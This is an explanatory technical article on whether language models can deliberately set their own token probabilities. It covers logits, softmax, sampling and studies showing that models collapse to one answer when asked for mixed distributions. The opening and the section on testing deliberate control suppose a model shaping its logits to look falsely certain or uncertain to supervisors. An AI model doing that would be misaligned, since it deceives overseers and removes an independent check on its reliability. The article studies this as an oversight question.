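# Whether language models can deliberately control their own output probabilities

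## Logits, sampling and what counts as deliberate control

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are short words, pieces of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. A separate program picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next token. Someone chatting with the model sees only the text. Developers can also record the probabilities, and some commercial interfaces return the highest few at each step.

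People who supervise models can use these probabilities to judge how sure a model is, since an answer with a probability of 0.98 looks more settled than one at 0.55. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work that estimates a model's uncertainty from the probabilities of its final tokens, or from the fraction of its responses that end in the correct answer. *GLOBE* (2026), a method for cutting a model's reasoning short, scores a trial answer by averaging the probabilities of its tokens. How well such scores track correctness is a separate question, but all these uses treat the probabilities as a by-product of the computation. If a model could set them on purpose, it could look sure of a guess, or unsure of something it had worked out, and its logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) would no longer give supervisors an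 independent check on what it says.

### From prompt to token

The network turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that blend in information from earlier tokens. To predict the next token, it uses only the resulting vector at the last position. It rescales that vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, a table of learned numbers with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes a model with vectors of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which therefore produces 50,257 logits at each step.

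A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the whole set into positive numbers that sum to one. With zᵢ for the logit of token i and T for the temperature, the formula is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is the token distribution: the probabilities over the next token at one position, given everything written so far. Temperature is a setting of the sampling program and not of the network. At T = 1, as Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, note, the program samples from the model's unmodified distribution.

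Adding the same constant to every logit cancels out of the fraction, so only differences between logits matter. The most useful difference is the logit gap, the distance between the two highest logits. At temperature 1 it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

z₁ − z₂ = ln(p₁ / p₂)

Suppose a user prompts a model to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. At temperature 1, the logit for A must exceed the logit for B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Temperature divides this gap before the softmax converts the logits to probabilities. At T = 0.5 the gap doubles, which squares the ratio of the two probabilities from 2.33 to 5.44. At T = 2 the gap halves, and the ratio falls to its square root, 1.53.

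Two more formulas describe what happens to the distribution. Entropy measures how spread out it is:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and, for two outcomes, at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The total variation distance between two distributions p and q runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no overlap. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) explains it as the largest possible difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same set of outcomes.

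| Temperature | Gap after division (nats) | A / B (percent) | Entropy (nats) | TV distance from 70/30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 84.5 / 15.5 | 0.43 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 70 / 30 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 60.4 / 39.6 | 0.67 | 0.096 |

Different distributions can have the same entropy. For example, a 70/30 split and a 30/70 split have equal entropy, though their total variation distance is 0.4. *Distribution Prompting* (2025) calls entropy "a lossy descriptor" for this reason. Becoming less certain when told to is therefore easier for a model than producing a requested 70/30 split.

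The 0.85-nat gap also doesn't determine the tokens' probabilities on its own, because the softmax denominator includes the entire vocabulary. Suppose the other 50,255 tokens in the example model were all 10 nats below A. Each would have a negligible probability, but together they would have about 61 percent, leaving A with 27 percent. Experimenters often avoid this problem by keeping only the permitted answers and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one, as *D-Models and E-Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) does.

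*Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) treats a language model as a next-token distribution paired with a sampling function, which takes the distribution and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. The random number supplies all the randomness, because the network computes the same logits every time it is given the same text, apart from rounding differences in the hardware. The simplest sampling method is to lay the tokens end to end on a line of length 1, each as long as its probability, and pick the token at the position given by the random number. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), fast implementations tend to use the Gumbel-max trick instead, which adds random noise from a particular distribution to every logit and picks the token with the highest total. Both methods give each token the same probability of being picked.

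Most samplers also reshape the distribution before drawing a token. *DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on faster decoding, gives the usual order as temperature, then top-k, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, then top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. For Qwen3, a family of open models, the recommended settings for reasoning are a temperature of 0.6, a k of 20 and a p of 0.95. These settings turn a 70/30 split between two tokens into roughly 80/20. With an 86/14 split, temperature raises the leading token to just over 95 percent, top-p then discards the other one, and the sampler returns the same answer every time.

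The same logits can produce very different behaviour under different samplers. Simmons gives the example of a model that assigns heads a probability of 51 percent and tails 49 percent. A greedy sampler, which always takes the most probable token, returns heads on every toss, so its total variation distance from a fair coin is 0.5. A sampler that draws from the top two tokens comes within about 0.01.

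Sampling temperature complicates any attempt by a model to hit a target probability. To produce a 70/30 split at temperature T, the logits need a gap of T × 0.85 nats, which is 0.42 at T = 0.5 and 1.69 at T = 2, but the model has no access to T unless someone puts it in the prompt. A fair test therefore measures the token distribution at temperature 1, before any truncation. The sampler can't correct logits that are far off. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a gap of 14.75 nats in OpenAI's GPT-4o when the prompt asked for 70/30. Reaching that target would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

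### The answer token, the chain of thought and repeated runs

The question "How likely is the model to answer A?" has several correct answers, depending on where the probability is measured. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has notation that distinguishes them, in which x is the prompt, z is a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its final answer) and y is the answer.

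If the model answers immediately, the relevant quantity is π(y | x), the token distribution at the first answer token. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. For example, if the vocabulary splits "42" into two digits, its probability is the probability of "4" times the probability of "2" given "4".

If the model reasons before answering, the token distribution at the answer is π(y | x, z), where z is the chain of thought sampled in that run. A different chain of thought can produce a very different distribution.

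The run distribution is how often each final answer appears when the same prompt runs many times independently. It averages over all the chains of thought the model might have written, each weighted by its probability:

P(y | x) = Σ_z π(y | x, z) π(z | x)

Zhou and colleagues state explicitly that this differs from π(y | x), the probability without thinking.

The distribution of answers across runs can differ greatly from the probabilities at the answer token in a single run. Suppose 70 percent of a model's chains of thought favour A and 30 percent favour B, and that after each chain the favoured answer has a probability of 0.999. Across runs, the probability of A is 0.7 × 0.999 + 0.3 × 0.001, or about 70 percent. But in any single run, the logits at the answer token show near certainty for one answer or the other. Bigelow and colleagues give a more natural example. Asked for the current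 British head of state, a model may write that the current year is 2021 and then answer Queen Elizabeth, or write 2024 and answer King Charles. The uncertainty is all in the year, which nearly determines the name that follows.

The quantities are equal when the answer is a single token, the model writes nothing before it, and the sampler runs at temperature 1 without truncation. Otherwise, researchers have to measure the run distribution separately. They cannot sum over every possible chain of thought, so they run the prompt repeatedly and count the answers. These counts are noisy. With 200 runs and a true rate of 70 percent, the measured rate will usually fall between about 64 and 76 percent. Researchers also have to decide how to count responses that contain no valid answer. Arabi and colleagues treat them as a separate outcome with a target probability of zero, so that a model cannot improve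 its score by giving such responses.

Gu and colleagues ask for a list of several hundred numbers in a single response and count how often each number occurs. These counts resemble a run distribution but are not one, because each number after the first can depend on the ones already written. In some models, the token distribution put nearly all the probability on one number at each step, yet the finished list still roughly matched the requested proportions. Such a list is some evidence of how the model keeps track of what it has written, but very little evidence of what it would do if asked once for a single number.

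### Describing a distribution, drawing from it and shaping logits

A model can respond to a request for "70 percent A, 30 percent B" by describing the distribution in writing. This is ordinary text production. The model needs to be confident about the characters "0.7", and no token distribution has to be uncertain. Drawing from the distribution means giving one answer per run, with A appearing in 70 percent of runs. Shaping its own logits means producing a 0.85-nat gap between the logits for A and B at the answer token.

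Describing a distribution is clearly separable from the other two. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe distributions accurately, but when a prompt asked for a spread of answers, its draws collapsed, meaning that nearly all the probability went to one answer.

The relationship between drawing and shaping depends on whether the model writes anything before its answer. As Jang and colleagues put it, "A deterministic network is not a randomness source"; the randomness comes from the sampler. If the model answers immediately, the only random event is the draw at the answer token, so the model can get the run distribution right only by getting the logits right. With a chain of thought, the sampler draws hundreds of tokens before the answer. Small random differences in wording can steer the reasoning towards A in some runs and B in others, and the answer token can then follow with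 near certainty. Good drawing by a reasoning model is therefore no evidence that it can shape its logits. A supervisor worried about the displayed probabilities should care mostly about shaping.

### A test for deliberate control

Here, a change in a token distribution counts as deliberate if it follows the instruction, reverses when the instruction reverses, and is not just an effect of different visible text. The term describes behaviour and implies nothing about what, if anything, the model experiences or intends.

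A model follows an instruction about its output probabilities if they change as requested, compared with a prompt that makes no request. The comparison is needed because models have strong defaults. In one experiment by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 runs when asked for 70 percent A and 30 percent B. It also answered A in all 200 runs with no instruction about probabilities, so this result alone does not show that the instruction had any effect.

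The same researchers got a more informative result when they swapped the numbers. Asked for 30 percent A and 70 percent B, the model answered B in all 200 runs. The instruction controlled which answer the model favored but not how strongly, since neither prompt produced a mixture. A model can thus control the direction of a shift in its probabilities without controlling the size. Both prompts also contain the same letters and numbers in a different arrangement, so it is hard to attribute the change to the mere presence of some word.

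The condition about visible text is in one sense impossible to meet, because with fixed weights a network's logits depend only on the text before them, and that text includes the instruction. The condition should exclude simpler ways of producing the same shift. A model told to be unsure might write "I may be wrong, but" before its answer, and those words would probably flatten the next token distribution even if a person had typed them. Measuring at the first answer token, or keeping everything between the instruction and the measured token identical across conditions, avoids this problem. Words in the prompt can also move probabilities by association, as when a long passage about B makes B more likely without any request. A control prompt with the same words and no request, or with the opposite request, detects this effect.

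Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models until their random numbers between one and ten came out nearly uniform, which shows that the architecture can produce flat distributions. But the developers chose that distribution and changed the weights to fit it, so the control was theirs. A model trained to follow whatever distribution a new prompt names would pass the test, even though the ability came from training, provided its weights stay fixed while the instruction varies.

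The visible-text condition also matters most to a supervisor. Anyone reading the transcript can see a written hedge and discount it, but they can't detect a shift in the logits from the transcript if the text is identical.

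## Asking a model to answer with stated probabilities

The most direct test of control is to state the probabilities in the prompt and see whether the answers follow them. A model told to answer "1" with probability 0.45 and "0" otherwise doesn't have to infer the target probabilities. If it answers immediately at temperature 1, it can comply only by making the logit for "0" about 0.2 nats higher than the logit for "1". In experiments from 2024 to 2026, most models instead gave one answer almost every time, usually the one with the higher stated probability.

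*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) reports an early version of the experiment that measured output probabilities directly. The researchers wrote short texts that describe a random event and stop just before the outcome, then told chat models to match their probabilities to the numbers in the text. In one text, a boy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. A model that followed the instruction would put just over 50 percent on red, a logit gap of 0.01 nats between the two colors. GPT-4o put 99.7 percent on red, a gap of nearly 6 nats.

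One study tested 12 models on thousands of problems in which the numbers given for two options determine the correct probabilities. A fixed rule that always puts 70 percent on the option with the larger number came closer to the correct probabilities than any of the models. OpenAI's models mostly favoured the larger number. Several open models often favoured an option because of its position, either first or second. GPT-4o-mini's pattern also depended on the colours. When white was the second option, the model tended to choose the first regardless of the counts.

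### A step at 50 percent

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" with probability 1 − p, making 100 separate calls for each value of p. At p = 0.45, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 percent of calls. Its share of "1" answers stayed near zero for p up to 0.5, then jumped to nearly 100 percent and stayed there. Seven other models, tested with p between 0.45 and 0.55, showed the same jump.

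Yang and Zhang first suspected the temperature, so they raised it from 1 to Gemini's maximum of 2, but the curve hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers, and Gu, De and colleagues (2026) report in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that they could not switch this reasoning off. The counts therefore estimate how answers are distributed across runs after a chain of thought. A higher temperature makes the wording of that reasoning more varied, but the runs still ended in the same answer. Yang and Zhang did not read the logits, which cannot be recovered from these counts.

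A model would produce this step if it were answering the question "Which of these is more likely?" Raising the requested probability from 49 to 51 percent changes the answer almost completely, but raising it from 10 to 40 percent has almost no effect.

Yang and Zhang also checked whether the models' preferences for particular words could explain the results. They replaced the digits with 11 pairs of words and asked for a 50/50 split. The strongest preference they found was in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose "sun" over "moon" 98 percent of the time. Gemini also mildly preferred the word that came first. When they lowered the requested probability of the first word to 49 percent, Gemini gave the other word in every call for all 11 pairs, including the one with "sun". This is good evidence that the model follows the instruction in some sense, because an association with the words themselves would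 have survived a one-point change.

The pattern is less consistent with three options. Yang and Zhang fixed the probability of "1" at 40 percent, varied the probability of "2", and gave the rest to "0". When "2" had 10 percent, "0" was the most likely answer at 50 percent. Its actual share ranged from 0 to 100 percent across five models, and some of the answers expected to be "0" were "1" instead. Yang and Zhang suggest a bias against "0", against the last option in the list, or both. Always choosing the most likely option therefore describes the two-option results well, but describes the results in general only roughly.

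### Mixtures that models work out and do not carry out

Coin-flip prompts are artificial, and a model might do better when randomizing its answers serves a purpose. Yang and Zhang tried a problem from genetics. RNA sequencing produces short fragments, called reads, and software assigns each read to the gene it came from. In the prompt, a read matches genes A and B equally well, while 1,000 earlier reads matched only A and 1,500 matched only B. The model has to assign the read so that the totals reflect the two genes' true activity. Always choosing B would inflate B's total, so the model should choose A 40 percent of the time.

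All five models that Yang and Zhang tested worked this out in their written reasoning, then answered A in almost none of the runs. When the researchers changed the read counts to imply other mixtures, the step at 50 percent came back.

Their second problem was a version of matching pennies, a game in which two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The model wins $1.50 if both choose heads and $1.00 if both choose tails. If the choices differ, it loses $1.50 after choosing heads and $1.00 after choosing tails. Let x be the probability that it chooses heads. Its expected winnings are

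- against heads: 1.5x − (1 − x) = 2.5x − 1
- against tails: −1.5x + (1 − x) = 1 − 2.5x

The two are equal at x = 0.4, and an opponent gains nothing from knowing the model plays this mixture. The models again derived a correct mixture but did not play it. As the payoffs varied, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 again produced a step, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 produced irregular curves that were also incorrect.

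The game is weaker evidence than the coin flips. The prompt describes a one-time game and includes no instruction to choose randomly. Against an opponent who plays heads half the time, always choosing tails earns as much as the 40/60 mixture, so a fixed answer is a mistake only if the opponent can predict it.

Gu, De and colleagues wrote a prompt without this loophole. The model is a security agent that must choose one of four servers to inspect. The prompt warns of an attacker who adapts to its behaviour and states that each server should have an equal chance of selection. Over 1,024 independent calls, the researchers recorded how often the model chose each server and calculated how well an attacker would do by always attacking the least-inspected one:

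attack success = 1 − minᵢ pᵢ

When inspections are split equally among the four servers, 75 percent of attacks succeed, and no inspection policy can do better. The success rate was 96.6 percent against Gemini 3 Flash, which gave its least-inspected server 3.4 percent of inspections. It was 99.9 percent against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which each inspected that server about once in 1,024 calls. The success rate depends only on the least-inspected server, so a model that divided its inspections evenly among the other three would also score very badly. Still, the attacker's advantage is real, and the models had explicit instructions to avoid it.

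### What the instruction does to the logits

Counting answers shows that models miss the target, but not how far their token distributions are from it. Jang and colleagues measured this distance in GPT-4o, which answered immediately in their tests. They recorded the logit gap between A and B with and without an instruction to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3.

Without the instruction, the gap was 6.50 nats in favour of A, which makes B about 1/665 as likely as A. The instruction needed to shrink this gap to 0.85 nats to produce the requested 70/30 split. Instead, it widened the gap to 14.75 nats, which makes B about 1/2,500,000 as likely as A.

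Reducing this gap to 0.85 nats would take a temperature of about 17 (14.75 divided by 0.85). At the interface's maximum of 2, the gap would still be 7.4 nats, and B would appear about once in 1,600 runs. A temperature of 17 would not really help either, because it would also shrink the gaps between A and every other token in the vocabulary. A token 30 nats below A would rise to nearly a fifth of A's probability, and with many thousands of such tokens, most responses would be neither A nor B.

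Jang and colleagues also measured the gap between the two highest logits for three other targets. The next table gives the gap and the temperature that would correct it.

| Requested split (percent) | Gap requested (nats) | Gap in GPT-4o (nats) | Temperature needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 / 30 | 0.85 | 14.75 | 17 |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.51 | 3.75 | 7 |
| 50 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 50 | 0 | 9.21 | none |
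| 40 / 30 / 15 / 10 / 5 | 0.29 | over 16 | over 55 |

When asked to choose among three answers with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the model gave them 98, 2 and 1 percent of the time over 200 calls. With a gap of 3.75 nats between the logits of the first two answers, the second should be about 2 percent as common as the first, which matches the counts. This agreement is expected when the model answers immediately after the prompt.

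For the 50/0/0/0/50 target, the prompt specified 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o answered 1 in all 200 calls, so it avoided the middle options as instructed but never answered 5. Changing the temperature can't fix this. An even split needs a logit gap of zero between 1 and 5, and dividing the gap of 9.21 by any finite temperature never gives zero.

Jang and colleagues think the model uses the instruction to identify a single answer. The widened gap fits this explanation, as does their swap test, where exchanging the two probabilities moved every answer from A to B. But the logit readings come from a handful of prompts on one model, released in 2024. When they tested other commercial models in the same paper, they only counted answers, so it is unclear how often asking for a mixture widens the gap in other models.

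### Choices with no likeliest answer

Models asked to choose uniformly still give some answers far more often than others. They can't be doing this by picking the most likely answer in the requested distribution, because all its answers are equally likely. When asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78 percent of calls. When the range was 1 to 10, it gave 7 in 97 percent of calls. Simulated coin flips came up heads 85 percent of the time. Random decimals between 0 and 1 clustered around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.29 for a uniform choice.

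Jang and colleagues then told GPT-4o not to give its most common answer, 42. It never gave 42 again, but 52 percent of its answers were now 37. It also followed the instruction "always output 5" exactly. The model can evidently push the probability of a named answer close to 0 or 1 on request, and the failures all involve probabilities in between.

Gu, De and colleagues ran a more formal test, with 1,024 independent draws from each model. They asked for a digit from 0 to 9, a decimal between 0 and 1, and a number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all of which reasoned before answering. For each set of draws, the researchers computed a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the draws came from the requested distribution. The highest of the twelve p-values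 was 1.8 × 10⁻⁴², and three of the four for digits were below 10⁻³⁰⁰.

The errors were large, though the tiny p-values alone don't show this, because 1,024 draws are enough to detect small errors. For the digits, if one digit were overrepresented and the other nine shared the remaining draws equally, that digit would need about 45 percent of the draws to produce a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁰. The best result, for Gemini 3.0 Pro on the normal distribution, corresponds to a difference of about 22 percentage points between the actual and requested share of numbers below some threshold.

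The order of the options also mattered, with the model favouring those near the middle of the list. When it was asked to choose uniformly from left, right, up, down and fire, it favoured "up". When the researchers moved "up" and "down" to the front, it favoured "left" and "right".

Some of the bias could come from the sampler, since the settings that Qwen's developers recommend sharpen the distribution and cut off its tail. Gu, De and colleagues therefore varied temperature, top-p and top-k one at a time. For uniform choices, the p-values stayed near zero at every setting. For the normal distribution, the best setting was a temperature of 1.8, with a p-value of 7 × 10⁻⁸. Changing the temperature can thus improve the fit considerably, but the output still failed the test. If this run also had 1,024 draws, the largest difference from the target distribution was only about 9 percentage points.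 At temperatures up to 10, the models often failed to put a number in the required box and gave more extreme numbers.

The researchers also read logits from Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, after switching off reasoning and asking for a uniformly random digit. Qwen3-8B put 97 percent of the probability on two digits, and OLMo put 69 percent on 3 and 15 percent on 7. These distributions are far from uniform, at total variation distances of 0.77 and 0.65, but the gaps between the top two digits are only about 0.75 and 1.5 nats. Models therefore collapse to different degrees, and GPT-4o, with a gap of 14.75 nats, is an extreme case. The base versions of Qwen3-8B and OLMo came much closer to uniform.

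### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A better prompt might help the models. Jang and colleagues tried ten prompts on GPT-4o, each with the same five targets: an even choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, the 70/30 split, and two uneven splits among five options. Eight prompts asked for one answer per call, and the other two asked for a description of the whole distribution.

| Prompt | What it contains | Mean TV distance |
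| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | Only the task | 0.52 |
| Feedback | The model's own skewed results over 200 runs | 0.47 |
| Apology | The user apologizes for being unclear and restates the target | 0.48 |
| Third person | The skewed results and the target, attributed to "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Named bias | A warning about collapse and an instruction to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Examples | Twenty shuffled answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
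| Silent steps | Four reasoning steps to follow without writing them down | 0.43 |
| Written algorithm | Steps for turning a self-chosen random number into an answer | 0.48 |
| List | Twenty answers in one response | 0.03 |
| Stated probabilities | Probabilities in writing, from which a separate program draws | 0.03 |

A program that always returned the most likely answer, or any one of those tied for most likely, would score 0.54 on these targets, where zero is a perfect match. The plain request scored barely better, and the best single-answer prompt scored only a fifth lower. Of the 40 combinations of single-answer prompt and target, 38 stayed above 0.20. The exceptions were the silent steps on the fair coin, at 0.11, and the named bias on the 70/30 split, at 0.125. The warning about collapse did not help consistently. On both uneven five-way targets, it produced a worse match than always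 giving the most likely answer would. The written algorithm failed partly because the numbers GPT-4o chose as "random" were far from uniform.

The two descriptive prompts succeeded on every target. For the stated probabilities, the remaining distance from the target is about what chance would produce, since 200 fair draws from these targets would miss by 0.04 on average. The lists of twenty matched the proportions but came out in nearly the same order each time, so the model was composing a list to fit the target rather than drawing twenty separate times. Jang and colleagues call the difference between the two groups of prompts the KNOWS/DOES split.

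One objection to asking for stated probabilities is that the prompt contains the target, so a model can describe a 70/30 split by copying two numbers. Successful copying is little evidence of what the model knows, and comparing it with sampling seems unfair.

The second comparison by Jang and colleagues avoids this problem because the prompt leaves the target out. They took 100 questions from opinion polls by the Pew Research Center, each with five possible answers. In one condition, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, using short profiles with details such as age, education and party. In the other, they asked it in a single call how the population's answers were distributed. The single description was closer to the real poll results, at a distance of 0.22, than the pooled individual answers, at 0.46.

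The individual answers barely varied. The researchers repeated 100 combinations of profile and question 50 times each, and 57 of the combinations produced the same answer every time. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the cause. GPT-4o's error in describing a question's results had almost no correlation with the error in its individual answers, and even on the 25 questions it described worst, the description was closer to the real results than the individual answers were (a distance of 0.34 against 0.49). The two tasks differ, since one asks about a population and the other asks the model to speak as one person. Drawing the profiles from people who had actually answered each question still left the distance at 0.48.

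The probabilities a model states can differ from its token probabilities even when it isn't trying to deceive its supervisor. For example, a model that writes "70 percent A" may assign almost no probability to the token B.

### Newer models and models trained for the task

GPT-4o is old, and newer models do not all collapse to the same degree. Jang and colleagues repeated their main test on five other models, counting answers over 200 calls. The next table shows the share of each model's most frequent answer. A model that followed the instruction would match the first column of numbers.

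| Target | Requested | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A or B, 70/30 | 70 | 100 | 77 | 100 | 83 | 99 | 99 |
| 5 or 4, 70/30 | 70 | 100 | 86 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| 1 or 5, evenly | 50 | 100 | 65 | 95 | 95 | 78 | 79 |
| Three options, 50/30/20 | 50 | 98 | 95 | 100 | 99 | 66 | 72 |
| Five options, 40/30/15/10/5 | 40 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 99 | 61 | 87 |

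Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers are as collapsed as GPT-4o's, but GPT-5.4's are not, and its 77 percent on the first target is close to the requested probability. GPT-5.4 also spread its random numbers from 1 to 100 much more widely, giving 59 different numbers in 200 calls. Uniform draws would give about 87.

Calling this control would be premature. The same model gave one answer 95 percent of the time when the prompt asked for 50/30/20, and 86 percent of the time for a second 70/30 split that used digits instead of letters. A model with generally flatter distributions would also land near some targets by luck. Yang and Zhang's method of varying p in small steps could settle this, but they used it on earlier models. If a model had control, its output probability would match p at each step, whereas other models' would jump abruptly.

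*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in a broader test of 448 problems, some of which name a distribution while others describe a random process in words or code. Each model answered each problem 100 times at temperature 1, with reasoning off by default, and passed if a statistical test did not reject its answers as samples from the target distribution. GPT-5.4 passed 15 percent of the problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5 percent, and Qwen-3.5-2B, a far smaller open model, 18 percent. No model passed 40 percent. Reasoning raised the scores somewhat.

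The test was lenient because, with 100 answers, a model passed if the share of its answers below every threshold was within about 22 percentage points of the correct share. A model that answered 90/10 when asked for 70/30 would therefore pass. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another audit from the same year, in which 10 of 11 models failed on all 15 distributions when each request was independent. All these experiments predate the frontier models of autumn 2026.

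None of this shows that language models can't follow stated probabilities. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on prompts that name a distribution and ask for one number from it. One of their two methods trains the token probabilities directly. If numbers that begin with 4 have a total probability of 30 percent in the requested distribution, the training target for the token "4" at the first position is 0.3. After the model has written "4", the targets for the next token are calculated the same way, using only numbers that begin with 4. This training took only 189 steps per model.

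Baldelli and colleagues then tested the models on 12 families of distributions that had not appeared in training. These included a two-outcome distribution and a choice among six outcomes with stated probabilities, which is very close to the requests that GPT-4o failed. They collected 1,000 independent answers per prompt and measured the logits, with reasoning switched off in the models that have it. The error in the answers fell by a factor of two to four for the median model. A measure of the mismatch between the token distributions and their targets fell by roughly a factor of ten. The improvement held when the prompts were reworded, with the fine-tuned models doing better on the worst of four new phrasings than the original models did on their best.

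This comes close to deliberate control of the logits in the sense used here, because the weights stay fixed while the prompt names a new distribution. The control is approximate, and in some models it weakened other abilities, especially arithmetic.

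## How training concentrates probability on one answer

Fine-tuning by Baldelli and colleagues taught models to roughly follow stated probabilities. Ordinary training doesn't aim to teach this ability, and parts of it hinder this ability. Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token of existing text. They then turn it into an assistant or a reasoning model through further stages, called post-training. Most of the concentration on single answers appears during post-training, but base models also miss many requested distributions, so post-training can't be the whole explanation.

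### What the training objectives favour

A base model learns by raising the probability of whichever token actually came next in the training text. Let qᵢ be how often token i follows some context and pᵢ the probability the model gives it. The average loss is

L = −Σᵢ qᵢ ln pᵢ

which is smallest when p equals q. If 70 percent of continuations are A and 30 percent are B, a model that puts 99 percent on A pays heavily for every B. The loss therefore preserves whatever spread the text has.

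Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same loss to example responses. Its effect depends on how varied the examples are. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computer programs, points out that the entropy of a fully trained model equals the entropy of its examples, which can be higher or lower than the model's initial entropy.

Reinforcement learning works differently. The model writes responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. With two possible answers, the average reward is

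R = p(A) × r(A) + (1 − p(A)) × r(B)

The expected reward is a linear function of p(A), the probability that the model answers A. If A scores even slightly higher than B, the best value of p(A) is 1. If the two score the same, every value of p(A) earns the same reward. A grader that sees one response at a time can't measure how often the model answers A, so nothing in the reward favours a requested 70/30 split. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which reduces the concentration on one answer but doesn't reward the requested split either. Jang and colleagues suggest scoring groups of responses together, but they did not test this.

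### Base models and their tuned versions

Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. Each model answered 200 times for each of the five targets from the prompt tests on GPT-4o. The next table gives the total variation distance for the uneven targets and the average over all five. It also includes two programs for comparison: one that always gives the most likely answer and one that always chooses evenly among the options.

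| Model or program | 70/30 | 40/10/0/10/40 | 50/20/10/10/10 | Average of all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the likeliest answer | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Even choice | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, base | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, tuned | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
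| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

On average, every tuned model did worse than its base model, and a second set of runs gave the same ordering. The tuned Qwen model got exactly the score that a program would get by always giving the same answer. Mistral's developers say they used supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the effect doesn't require that kind of reinforcement learning.

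The base models' lower scores don't show that the models follow the stated probabilities. All three missed both uneven five-way targets by at least 0.30, and none of their averages beat the program that ignores the numbers. A model with fairly flat distributions will do well when the target is flat, regardless of the prompt. The base models did beat choosing evenly on the 70/30 split, which could mean that they used the numbers or just that they leaned towards A. Swapping the two probabilities would help separate these explanations.

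Tuning doesn't make every target harder to hit. The tuned Llama model came within 0.02 of the 70/30 target, about as close as 200 draws from the correct distribution would come, while its base model missed by 0.15.

The gap between describing a distribution and drawing from it exists before instruction tuning, although it is smaller than afterward. When Jang and colleagues asked the base Llama model for lists of twenty answers, the lists came within 0.17 of every target. For the 50/20/10/10/10 target, the list missed by 0.11 and the separate answers by 0.30. Lack of knowledge therefore does not obviously explain the base models' errors.

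Gu, De and colleagues made a similar comparison at the level of token probabilities, by reading the logits of base models in their random-digit test too. These are the first-token percentages for OLMo-3-7B before and after its training as a reasoning model:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 10.3 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
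| Think | 0.6 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 69.4 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 0.07 | 15.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

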